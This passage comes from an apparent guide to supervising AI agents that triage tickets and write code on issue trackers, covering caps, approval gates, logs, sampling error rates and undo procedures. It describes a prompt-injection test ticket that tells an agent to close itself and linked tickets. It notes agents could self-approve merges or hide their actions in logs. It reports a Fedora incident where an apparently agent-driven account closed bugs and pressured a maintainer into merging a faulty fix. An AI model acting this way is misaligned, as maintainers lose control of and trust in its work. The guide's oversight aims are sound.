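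A fixed cap doesn't adjust when half the team is on holiday. The team can add a second limit on how many of the agent's tickets may be open at once, using the same skip rule that stopped the triage agent when too many of its labels were unreviewed. With a limit of ten, the agent files nothing until someone settles some of the old ones. (The rule checks only before a run starts, so with nine open and two filed, the total can reach 11.)

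With a cap, the agent will sometimes find a real bug and not file it. That is uncomfortable, but without the cap the bug would wait in a long queue and delay the others. The agent should file the bugs most likely to affect users and keep the other drafts for another night. It should report a possible security hole privately to the person responsible for security right away, even if it has reached the cap.

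### Holding drafts outside the backlog

Even two tickets a night will clutter the backlog if they are unwanted. The agent can instead put its drafts somewhere separate, such as a private list, and a maintainer can move the good ones into the tracker. GitHub's workflows can also create tickets in a different repository, which keeps them away from everyone who watches the main one.

curl's "assess" label does part of this job, because it separates claims from confirmed vulnerabilities. But those tickets are already on the public tracker, where every new one notifies people. The 45 scanner findings had a better holding area, though nobody had planned it as one. They arrived as a bundle of files, and Stenberg turned them into tickets over several days to soften the impact on the team.

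Drafts also need an expiry date, or the holding area will become a second backlog. If nobody has picked up a draft after, say, 14 days, a script can archive it. Users' tickets shouldn't be closed for inactivity alone (see the triage section), but archiving an agent's draft doesn't dismiss anyone's report, and the agent can find the bug again. The agent should raise an archived issue again only if it has new evidence, such as a user's report of the same failure. Security findings shouldn't expire until a person has judged them.

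A draft that reports a real bug may expire because everyone was busy, just as 71 of the AI-found reports closed without a comment. If many drafts expire unread, the team should lower the cap or stop the agent.

Every ticket needs a named owner before it enters the backlog. Liu and colleagues recommend that an agent's finding stay a draft until a person has verified its main claim, and that the same person then answer questions and rerun tests. Automatically assigning the ticket to a maintainer isn't enough, because she may never have agreed to look after it. A better test is to have the owner write the first paragraph in a few plain sentences, as Stenberg asks of reporters on daniel.haxx.se. An owner who can't explain the bug that briefly doesn't yet understand it well enough to file it. The agent's evidence can follow, with the observed failure first and any suspected cause in a separate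 part. This layout also suits a coding agent that later picks up the ticket.

Creating tickets should therefore stay at propose, with the owner approving each draft by moving it. Tickets that report the result of a fixed check are a reasonable exception. scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has a script account that files a ticket when the project's automated tests fail. Ran and colleagues counted 45 of these tickets in their seven-month sample, about one every five days. The maintainers chose what the script looks for, and there are few enough tickets to read. A team can let an agent file such tickets under act and report, provided the agent updates the existing ticket when the same test fails again.

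## Letting a ticket start coding work

When changing a ticket's status, label or assignee can start a coding agent, permission to edit tickets is also permission to have code written and, in some set-ups, to change the main branch. This is why the earlier table put starting coding work at "propose".

OpenAI and Atlassian have both built systems that instead start agents from the issue board day and night, without a person choosing each run.

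### How Symphony runs a board

Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, describe OpenAI's Symphony. It is a written specification, with a sample implementation, for a program that watches an issue tracker and runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on the tickets. OpenAI expects teams to build their own versions. With the default settings, Symphony works like this:

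1. Every 30 seconds, it asks Linear for tickets with the status "Todo" or "In Progress". It skips a "Todo" ticket if an unfinished ticket blocks it.
2. It sorts the tickets by priority and then by age, and starts agents until ten are running.
3. It gives each ticket its own folder, called a workspace, and starts the agent there. The agent's instructions come from a template, `WORKFLOW.md`, into which Symphony can insert the ticket's title, description and labels.
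4. When the agent finishes a turn, Symphony checks the ticket's status. If the status is still active, the agent gets another turn, up to 20 in a row.
5. If an agent shows no activity for five minutes, Symphony stops it and tries again. The wait before each retry starts at ten seconds and doubles up to a maximum of five minutes.
6. When the work is ready for a person, the agent moves the ticket to a status such as "Human Review".

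The agent's next step therefore depends on the ticket's status. In the workflow file that comes with Symphony, a person who approves the pull request moves the ticket to "Merging", and the agent merges the code. If the reviewer wants changes, the ticket goes to "Rework" and the agent starts again on a new branch.

Changing the status can also stop a run. If someone moves a ticket to a finished status, Symphony stops the agent and deletes the workspace. "Duplicate" is a finished status by default. So if the 2 a.m. triage agent wrongly marks ticket 31 as a duplicate while a coding agent is working on it, any unpushed code is lost, and reopening the ticket won't restore it.

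The settings don't limit the number of retries. An agent that fails immediately every time could restart more than 80 times between 2 a.m. and 9 a.m., so a team needs a spending limit as well.

Symphony only reads the tracker, and the agents change the tickets. Kotliarskyi and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave its agents a tool that can send any request to Linear. The tool hides the access token from the agent but lets the agent use all of the token's permissions. Symphony has no equivalent of GitHub's write job to check each request, so an agent could move its own ticket to "Merging". The specification leaves approvals and sandboxing to whoever builds the system. Symphony's README, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, describes it as a preview for "testing in trusted environments".

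Symphony's agents may also file follow-up tickets for the team to consider when they notice a slow function or a possible improvement outside their current task. According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, agents later pick up many of these tickets. The workflow file has an instruction for agents to put new tickets in "Backlog", a status Symphony ignores, and leave them there until a person moves them to "Todo". The rule is sensible, but it is only an instruction to the model.

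### What the 500% figure leaves out

Some teams at OpenAI merged 500% more pull requests, or six times as many, in their first three weeks with Symphony. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't give the starting numbers or say how the other teams did. One ticket can produce several pull requests, so the count can rise faster than the amount of finished work. Three weeks is also a short time in which to discover bad changes.

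The post doesn't report how many changes the teams later reverted, how long reviewing took, or how many pull requests merged without a person reading them. The last figure would be the most useful to a team deciding whether to copy the system. A team can estimate its own by counting the agent's merged pull requests that have no approval or comment from a person, but this will be an underestimate because some people approve without reading.

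But the same post argues that OpenAI was wrong to organise its work around merged pull requests, because they are only "a means to an end".

### Jira's agent loops

In September 2026, Atlassian announced agent loops for Jira. A loop continuously scans the backlog for "well-defined, unassigned" tickets and passes them to Jira's own coding agent, which writes and tests a change and opens a pull request. At the time, the loops were in private early access, so most Jira customers couldn't use them.

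Atlassian announced several controls alongside the loops. A team can choose which Jira and Confluence spaces an agent may access, though Atlassian said this was months from general release. Teams can also write coding standards for each repository. A separate agent checks every pull request against those standards, and people decide whether to merge it.

Atlassian describes no step where a person approves a ticket before the agent starts. The two criteria, that a ticket is unassigned and well-defined, are a poor substitute for approval. A ticket may be unassigned because the team doesn't want the work done, and "well-defined" describes how the ticket is written, not whether the team wants the work. Agents write very tidy tickets, so one that an agent files overnight with a reproduction and a suggested fix, but no assignee, meets both criteria.

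A team with access to the loops could collect new tickets in a space the agent can't access and have a person move selected tickets to a space it can access.

Alerts can also start coding work. Atlassian's *Connect any coding agent to your system of record* describes how an alert can lead to a bug ticket, after which an automation rule starts an agent that looks for the cause and drafts a pull request. The bug may already have a proposed fix when someone first sees it. This is easier to justify than scanning the whole backlog, because a team that sets up an alert has already said that it wants to know about that kind of failure, and it probably wants the failure fixed.

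### The case for continuous dispatch

Supporters argue that people can supervise only a few agents at once. At OpenAI, most engineers could manage three to five sessions before they began forgetting which was doing what. If agents take work from the board instead, nobody has to start each session, watch it or restart it when it stalls. Atlassian makes the same argument for running Symphony with Jira, where engineers can read the plan and progress on the ticket instead of watching the session.

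OpenAI's engineers also found that they tried more ideas. They could file a ticket for a prototype and throw it away if they didn't like the result. Kotliarskyi and colleagues put the cost of a failed attempt at "near zero". A product manager and a designer began filing feature requests directly, and got back a video of each feature working.

They admit that engineers could no longer correct an agent partway through and that some results missed the point entirely. Ambiguous problems and those that needed a lot of judgement still went to engineers working directly with Codex.

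### Review as the bottleneck

The main objection to continuous dispatch is that engineers would run short of attention for reviewing work instead of for starting it. Suppose a team of five engineers merges 20 pull requests a week and spends half an hour reviewing each, or ten hours a week. If the number of pull requests rises sixfold, as it did on some of OpenAI's teams, reviewing takes 60 hours, or 12 per engineer. They might manage that, since agents now write the code. But the approval studies described earlier suggest that people would read the last pull request of the day much less carefully than the first.

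Atlassian's figures give the objection some support. In July 2026, Atlassian reported that engineers' use of AI had risen 65% while development speed had improved only about 10%. It listed review among the bottlenecks, along with planning and maintenance. Atlassian sells tools for all three, so it has an interest in this diagnosis.

A supporter could reply that more pull requests needn't mean worse ones. For example, a team could double its pull requests while the share later reverted stays the same.

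If the share of pull requests that are reverted stays the same, that would be a good sign about broken code, because a flood of careless changes should raise it. But at the same share, twice as many pull requests still means twice as many reverts. Reverts are also weak evidence of whether anyone wanted the change. A feature that works but that nobody needed will probably stay in the product, and the team will have to maintain it.

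Continuous dispatch also needs a limit on work awaiting review. With ten agents running and an hour per ticket, Symphony could produce 70 pull requests between 2 a.m. and 9 a.m., which would take 35 hours to review at half an hour each. Its default limit caps only the number of agents running, so finished work can still pile up. A team should add a rule that no new work starts while, say, ten or more pull requests are waiting for review.

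### A loop in which nobody decides

Suppose a team has given four agents one job each.

- At 2:10 a.m., the first agent is diagnosing a crash when it notices that exporting a large project uses a lot of memory. It opens ticket 58, which proposes rewriting the export code.
- At 2:20, the second agent triages ticket 58. The ticket is clear, repeats no older ticket and has a good test case, so the agent moves it to "Todo".
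- At 2:21, the third agent picks it up. By 3:05 it has changed 600 lines and all the tests pass.
- At 3:10, the fourth agent reviews the pull request. The code does what the ticket asks and follows the team's standards, so the agent approves it.

A maintainer finds a pull request for the export feature with passing tests, an approving review and a link to a well-written ticket. It looks like something a colleague asked for, but the team plans to remove the feature next month. None of the agents was assigned to check for that. Each checked its own step and assumed that somebody wanted the work because a ticket existed.

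If the team also lets agents merge, the new code is already in the product by nine.

Having more agents check the work doesn't solve this. A fifth agent could look for plans that conflict with the ticket, and might find the one about the export feature if someone had written it down. That would be a useful check, but the agent would still be guessing what the team wants. Astro's pipeline partly solves this by opening a pull request only after the person who reported the bug has confirmed the fix, so at least one person wanted the fix.

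### A gate at "ready" or a gate at merge

A person has to approve the work at some point between the first agent's ticket and the merge, or nobody will have decided that it was wanted. They can approve it when the ticket becomes ready for coding or when the code is ready to merge.

| | Gate at "ready" | Gate at merge |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the team want this change? | Is this code good enough to ship? |
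| What she reads | The ticket | The code, the test results and the ticket |
| What a refusal wastes | The time spent reading the ticket | A coding run and some review time |
| What can get through | Bad code for a good ticket | Good code that nobody wanted |
| If the ticket is hostile | She may spot it before a coding agent reads it | A coding agent has already acted on it |

The gate at "ready" may save the maintainer little or no time. Suppose agents propose 20 tickets, the team wants eight of them, and each takes her two minutes to read. Reading them all takes 40 minutes and prevents 12 unwanted pull requests. The gate saves her time only if refusing a finished pull request takes more than 40/12, or about 3.3, minutes. She could probably refuse most of them faster than that if she always began by asking whether she wanted the change.

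But she probably won't begin there. She is more likely to look for mistakes in the code, and if she finds none, refusing the pull request feels like throwing away good work. A ticket with no code yet is much easier to turn down. The gate also ensures that a person reads any stranger's ticket before it reaches an agent that can write code, which is reason enough to have it on a public project.

The gate only holds back tickets that nobody has chosen. People often can't tell whether they want something until they see it working, as a supporter of continuous dispatch might point out, but an engineer who files a ticket for a prototype and sets it to "Todo" herself has already decided that it's worth trying.

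She doesn't have to approve every ticket separately either. At OpenAI, an agent may write a plan for a large project and, once the engineers are happy with it, break it into tickets. Approving the plan can reasonably count as approving those tickets, provided anything the agent adds later goes to "Backlog". A team could also give standing approval for a routine chore such as removing expired feature flags (switches that turn features on and off), much as Apache Magpie does for its short list of automatic merges.

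A person also has to approve the code before it is merged, because a good ticket can still lead to bad code. Even the best-written tickets in Sayagh's study of Copilot sometimes led to pull requests that maintainers didn't merge. Atlassian's *Jira WORKFLOW.md Generation Prompt* (2026), which helps teams set up Symphony with Jira, includes a question about whether agents should open pull requests or merge directly into the main branch. A team should choose pull requests, because with direct merging the last person to approve the work does so before the code exists.

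### Keeping agents from opening the gate

Requiring approval at "ready" works only if agents can't mark tickets "ready" themselves. In GitHub's workflows, a team can leave the label that starts coding off the list of labels agents can apply, as with "ok-to-close". Symphony has no such list, but a team that builds its own version can make the program check who moved the ticket to "Todo" before each run, and start only if it was someone allowed to approve work.

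This check fails if the agents use a maintainer's own token, as does Claude Code's check on who triggered a run. Atlassian's set-up prompt asks for an email address and a Jira token, and an engineer in a hurry may supply her own.

The first launch can also start work on old tickets. A board may already have 200 of them in "Todo", left there when that status only meant that somebody might get to them one day. Atlassian's prompt makes the user approve which statuses start work, but that approval covers every ticket with those statuses. The prompt also offers a list of labels that a ticket must have, which is empty by default. If the team requires a new label such as "approved-to-code", the agent won't start on the old tickets until a person has looked at them and added the label.

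The approval should also apply only to the text the person read. On GitHub, a reporter can edit her description after a maintainer approves the ticket, and the coding agent would receive the new version. The program can store a fingerprint of the text at approval, as the triage agent does to spot edited tickets. If the text has changed, the program can send the ticket back to a person.

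## Checking the night's work and changing the agent's permissions

At 9 a.m., a maintainer has about 15 minutes to check the 2 a.m. run. The agent has labelled 11 tickets as bugs, posted four fixed-wording requests for details and proposed closing five duplicates. It has left the other 20 tickets alone.

If her digest listed everything in ticket order, she might reach the closures last, when she is least alert. It should put the costliest items first:

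1. Problems with the run itself, such as an early stop, a cap it reached, or a ticket that seemed to contain instructions for the agent.
2. The five proposed closures. She reads all of them, with both reports side by side.
3. The four requests for details. She reads these too, because the reporters have already received them.
4. Ten tickets that a script picks at random from all 40.

The random sample comes from the tickets rather than the agent's changes. If the agent overlooks a report of lost data, it makes no change, so a sample of changes would miss that ticket.

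Next.js's agents send a daily recap and any high-priority findings to Slack, according to Hernanz. GitHub says that its `gh aw logs` command lists recent runs with their length and estimated cost, and that `gh aw audit` examines a single run. Both commands organise their output by run, so a team that wants a digest organised by consequence has to build it from its own log.

### A log with an undo for every action

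Apache Magpie requires a log of everything an agent writes, and counts any action that people can't see or undo as a bug. Each entry in its log holds the time, the maintainer who confirmed the change, the text of the proposal, the exact change and the skill (Magpie's name for a file of agent instructions) that led to it. Nobody confirms individual changes in an unattended run, so the entry should instead name whoever granted the permission. An entry for one label might look like this:

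| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 212, 2:14 a.m. |
| Permission | Inert labels, granted by Priya on 2 November |
| Ticket and change | Ticket 17: no labels before, "bug" after |
| Reason | The reporter describes a crash and includes an error trace |
| Confidence | High |
| Versions | The exact model, and revision 9 of the instructions |
| Undo | Remove "bug" if it is still there and nobody has edited the labels since |

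The condition in the last row matters if someone undoes the change days later. By then an engineer may have confirmed the bug and reorganised the labels, and a careless undo would wipe out her work.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, because a hijacked agent could hide what it had done. Apache Magpie also keeps private details out of its log and refers to people by coded identifiers, which only a maintainer's own machine can translate back.

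### What a sample can show

If the agent handles 40 tickets a night and agrees with the maintainers on 96% of them, it gets an average of about 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 wrong a night. The chance of a night with no mistakes is 0.96^40, or about 20%. So the maintainer should expect to find mistakes on most nights, and one wrong label is no reason to stop the agent.

The 96% is uncertain. If it comes from 96 matches in 100 checked tickets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%, or 0.6 to 4 mistakes a night. Even 90% would be accurate enough for labels, which need to be right only about 75% of the time by the earlier calculation.

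A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no mistakes in *n* tickets is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A team that finds no mistakes in *n* tickets can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Clean cases, with no mistakes | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
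| 100 | 3% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 720 | 0.42% |

If approving an action takes half a minute, a 2% limit would suit one whose mistakes each waste about 25 minutes. The last row applies to closures, assuming, as before, that a wrong one wastes two hours. At five proposed closures a night, the team would need 144 nights without a mistake to meet that standard.

Even Next.js's record, which mostly reflects people's decisions, falls just short of that standard. If its three reopened tickets were the only mistakes among 1,462 closures, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

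Before it starts checking, the team should decide how many cases to check. One mistake in 150 raises the upper limit on the agent's error rate to about 3.2%, and getting back under 2% takes about 240 cases in total, with no second mistake. If the team restarts the count after each mistake, even a poor agent will eventually get through 150 cases in a row without one. The arithmetic is also valid only if the cases are independent, so thirty reports of the same crash count for much less than thirty different tickets.

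### Measuring agreement fairly

An agent can have a high overall agreement rate and still do badly on an important type of decision. Suppose a team checks 100 of the agent's decisions, of which 90 are labels and ten are duplicate matches. The agent gets every label right but four of the matches wrong. It scores 96% overall but only 60% on duplicates, where mistakes do more harm.

The same thing can happen within a single action. On a tracker where 90% of tickets are bugs, an agent that labels everything "bug" is right 90% of the time but never finds a documentation problem. So the team should keep a separate count for each label. If a label turns up once a night, random sampling would take months to collect enough cases, so it is easier to check every one.

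The reviewer also has to judge the ticket before she sees the agent's answer. If she saw the answer first and caught only 39% of wrong labels, the same share as for hidden defects in the coding study, an agent that was wrong 10% of the time would appear to be wrong only 4% of the time. The agreement rate would then be 96%.

Under act and report, the agent has already labeled the ticket by morning, so if the maintainer opens the tracker, she will see its label before choosing her own. A script can instead copy the titles and descriptions of the ten sampled tickets onto a blank form, then show her the agent's labels after she has chosen hers. When the two differ, a second maintainer should decide which label is right, since the first maintainer may be wrong.

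It's worth having two maintainers label the same 50 tickets at least once. If they agree on only 92%, the labels have unclear definitions, and the team should clarify them before attributing labeling errors to the agent.

### Checking a busier tracker

Checking needn't take longer as the tracker gets busier. A random sample's precision depends almost entirely on its size, so 100 tickets give about as precise an estimate for a backlog of 10,000 as for one of 1,000.

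On an ordinary morning, checking nine closures and comments at half a minute each takes 4.5 minutes, and judging ten sampled tickets at a minute each takes ten. If the project grows to 400 new tickets a night, the sample still takes ten minutes, but the closures and comments would grow to 90 and take 45 minutes. If the team keeps the caps at five closures and four comments, the total stays at about 15 minutes. The extra duplicates then stay open longer, which is untidy but does little harm.

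The number of mistakes grows with the number of labels. At a 4% error rate, 400 labels include 16 wrong ones, and a sample of ten will usually contain none of them. If each wrong label wastes two minutes, the project loses 32 minutes a night, while approving all 400 labels would take more than three hours. Sampling measures how often the agent is wrong but can't be relied on to find individual mistakes, so it suits only work where each mistake does little harm.

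The daily samples add up to 50 tickets a week, which is enough to notice a large change in the error rate. If the true rate is still 4%, six or more mistakes will turn up in only about one week in 70. If it has risen to 20%, they will turn up in about 95% of weeks. A rise to 10% is harder to spot because they would turn up in only 38% of weeks. The team should therefore also watch the monthly total.

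### How an agent earns a permission

Before an agent runs on a schedule, Apache Magpie expects it to pass at least three kinds of test: a clear case, one that calls for judgement, and an attempted prompt injection for every step that reads outside text. For example, an injection test might use a ticket that falsely says the maintainers have resolved it, then tells the agent to close it and everything linked to it. The agent passes if it flags the text and doesn't obey it. A team should run each test many times, because a model may pass once and fail the next time. Even thirty passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

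The team next runs a trial on real tickets, in which the agent proposes changes without making them. GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains that the `staged: true` setting shows previews of these changes in the run's summary. The tickets stay unlabelled during the trial, so without its record of finished tickets, the agent will judge the same 40 every night. If the team does ten blind checks each workday, it will have 100 cases after two weeks.

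Then one kind of action can go live while the others remain previews:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [documentation, unreviewed]
    target: "*"
    max: 10
  add-comment:
    staged: true
    target: "*"
    max: 4
```

The agent can now apply one real label, "documentation", along with the "unreviewed" marker. Its comments appear only in the preview. If the agent applies the label well, the team can add "question" to the list, and later "bug". GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* similarly advises starting with conservative limits and raising them as needed.

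A trial permission can also have an end date. In GitHub's *Ephemerals*, the `stop-after` setting prevents new runs after a deadline, so a forgotten trial ends by itself. Recompiling the workflow doesn't move the deadline by default, so the team has to extend it deliberately.

Astro and Next.js both started with people in charge and automated more later. Next.js's published review lasted less than four weeks, a short trial before letting agents close tickets alone. However, the weekly cap and the right of appeal limit the damage from mistakes.

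### Magpie's test for contributors

Apache Magpie sets much stricter conditions for the automatic merges described earlier, which it calls its "Agentic Autonomous" mode. It first requires a trial of its triage, mentoring and drafting modes lasting at least two release cycles, and evidence that the project serves contributors better, not just faster. Apache Magpie's *Modes* gives the trial period as two quarters and adds a fourth mode to the list. It also says the autonomous mode is still off, with no skills written for it, so nobody has tested these conditions yet.

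Apache Magpie's *Contributor-sentiment evaluation methodology* explains how to gather the evidence. It compares a period with the agent to an equally long period just before it. Each period lasts two release cycles or six months, whichever is longer. All four measures must pass.

| Measure | How a project calculates it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Classify maintainers' first replies to a random sample of newcomers as welcoming, neutral or dismissive | No rise in the dismissive share |
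| Waiting time | Median time until a project member replies, leaving out bots | Up by no more than 50% |
| Returning newcomers | Share of first-time code contributors who open another pull request within six months | Down by no more than 10 percentage points |
| Reviewer load | How unevenly reviews fall on reviewers, from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one person does everything) | Up by no more than 0.10 |

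Leaving out bots is a good choice, because otherwise an agent could make the waiting time look good by greeting everyone within seconds. But the measures are noisy on a small project. With 20 newcomers in each period, two people who happen not to return would use up the whole 10-point allowance. The third measure is also slow, since the project has to wait six months after a newcomer's first pull request closes. These limits can detect a decline, but passing all four is little evidence of better health, because a project could pass while getting slightly worse on most of them. Apache Magpie itself calls the numbers indicators for a person to weigh.

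The third measure counts only people who submit code, which is the larger gap for an issue tracker. It can miss a user whose bug report the agent wrongly closed, because that user may never have planned to submit code. A team can add a similar measure for reporters, such as the share of first-time reporters who answer a request for details or file a second ticket.

Astro's maintainers had worried that automated replies would feel impersonal and distance them from their users. According to Phillips, that didn't happen, and they now talk to users more, partly because they spend more time on the project's Discord chat. This is the maintainers' own impression, and some users may disagree. Magpie's measures wouldn't capture the improvement because they mostly use data from GitHub.

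### When to take a permission away

In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to Fedora's mailing lists about a contributor's account that seemed to be using an AI agent to resolve bugs, with "erratic" results. According to Borisov, in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*, the account had assigned itself bugs in packages it didn't maintain. It closed some reports as not being bugs, and others before a fix had reached Fedora's users. It also submitted a faulty fix and answered a maintainer's objections with more generated text until the maintainer gave in and merged it. The maintainers of Fedora's installer reverted one such change, but two related ones had already been released.

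The account's owner said that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had nothing to do with the agent. Fedora removed the account's group privileges. Tux Machines' *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reported in June that the motive was still unknown.

The Fedora case shows how damage can be hard to see one ticket at a time. A single reassignment looks routine, and Williamson had to go through the account's history to find out how much it had done. A digest that compares each night's totals with the usual ones would make a sudden run of reassignments obvious. The case is poor evidence of how an approved triage agent would behave, since Fedora hadn't set up this agent.

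A team should agree in advance on what will cost the agent a permission:

| Trigger | Immediate change | Before restoring the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more mistakes in a week's 50 checks, or a clear rise in corrections by colleagues | Return the affected action to propose | Find the cause and check a new sample |
| A new model or changed instructions | Preview every action | Rerun the tests and check a new sample |
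| A sudden flood of tickets | Keep the caps and return comments to propose | Check a sample from the flood |
| A reporter's complaint about a wrong closure | Stop automatic closing | Read all the recent closures |

When the model changes, earlier results no longer describe the agent the team is running, so the team should pin the exact model version, if the vendor allows it, to prevent unnoticed updates. Astro's triage code was originally in the project's main repository, and Phillips compares changing it there to working on live infrastructure without a safety net. The maintainers moved it to a separate repository, where they can test changes before they affect real tickets.

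Issue trackers do get flooded. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. Tickets in a flood may be very different from those in the team's sample, so the agent may be less accurate on them.

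One complaint is enough reason to pause the agent's ticket closures, because most people whose tickets it wrongly closes will never complain, and the pause means only a few mornings of manual approval. Anyone on the team should be able to withdraw a permission at once, without waiting for a meeting.

### Stopping the agent at night

A single operation in GitHub's workflows disables every agent workflow in a repository, but only people with the admin or maintainer role can use it. A volunteer who sorts tickets may not have either role, so the team needs to name someone who does and can be reached overnight.

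The operation may also be missing, because GitHub generates the maintenance workflow that contains it only if the team's configuration enables certain features, such as automatic expiry of the tickets an agent creates. The triage configuration shown earlier enables none of them. A team can get the workflow by setting `action_failure_issue_expires` in `aw.json`. The team should try the off-switch once before needing it.

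Preventing new runs doesn't necessarily end the current one. For example, the `stop-after` deadline lets existing runs finish. Whoever responds should also cancel the active run, and revoke the agent's token if someone may have stolen it. On most nights nobody will be watching, so an ordinary script should disable the agent when it makes far more changes than usual.

Even removing an agent's permissions can cause problems. In July 2026, a user of OneDev, a code-hosting system with its own issue tracker, removed a setting that had let its AI users work with everyone and on every project. Siddiqui reports in *Thousands of comments created after removing AI user entitlement permissions* that OneDev then posted a refusal when one AI user mentioned another. The refusal mentioned the first AI user, which triggered another refusal. This loop created thousands of comments, and the server hung.

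As with Gemini CLI's labels, the comments came from fixed rules, not a model's judgement. The loop started because the agents were still active when their permissions changed. It is safer to disable the agents, change their permissions, and then turn them back on one at a time.

### Undoing a bad run

Siddiqui wrote a script to delete the comments in OneDev, but OneDev recorded each deletion as a new entry, and about 8,000 of these crashed his browser. The support account's first database commands failed. A developer then suggested deleting all of that day's change entries, which would also have erased the record of any changes people had made.

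GitHub can replay a past run's writes, but its list of maintenance operations has none for reversing them, so a team has to prepare its own undo script. Suppose the maintainer finds that the 2 a.m. agent has misread a new ticket template and put wrong labels on most of the 40 tickets. She can undo the run in this order:

1. **Stop everything involved.** She disables the agent and any automation that reacts to labels. The agent looks for tickets without labels, so if it were still on, it would relabel each ticket as soon as she cleaned it up.
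2. **List the changes.** GitHub's workflows can mark the comments and tickets they create with the run that produced them. A label has no text to hold such a mark, so for labels she needs the log.
3. **Decide how much to reverse.** If most of the labels are wrong, removing them all is quicker than judging each one. Wrong closures deserve the same treatment, because reopening a true duplicate wastes a few minutes while leaving a real bug closed may lose it.
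4. **Try a few first.** The script reverses five tickets, and she looks at the results, including any notifications it sent. It then does the rest, skipping tickets that someone has edited since the run and listing them for her.
5. **Hide bad comments.** On GitHub, hiding a comment collapses it without deleting it. If a comment misled a reporter, the maintainer should also post a short correction, since the reporter has probably already read the original.

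The tickets the agent had trouble labeling then go into its test set with the correct labels. The agent has to label them correctly before it labels anything by itself again.
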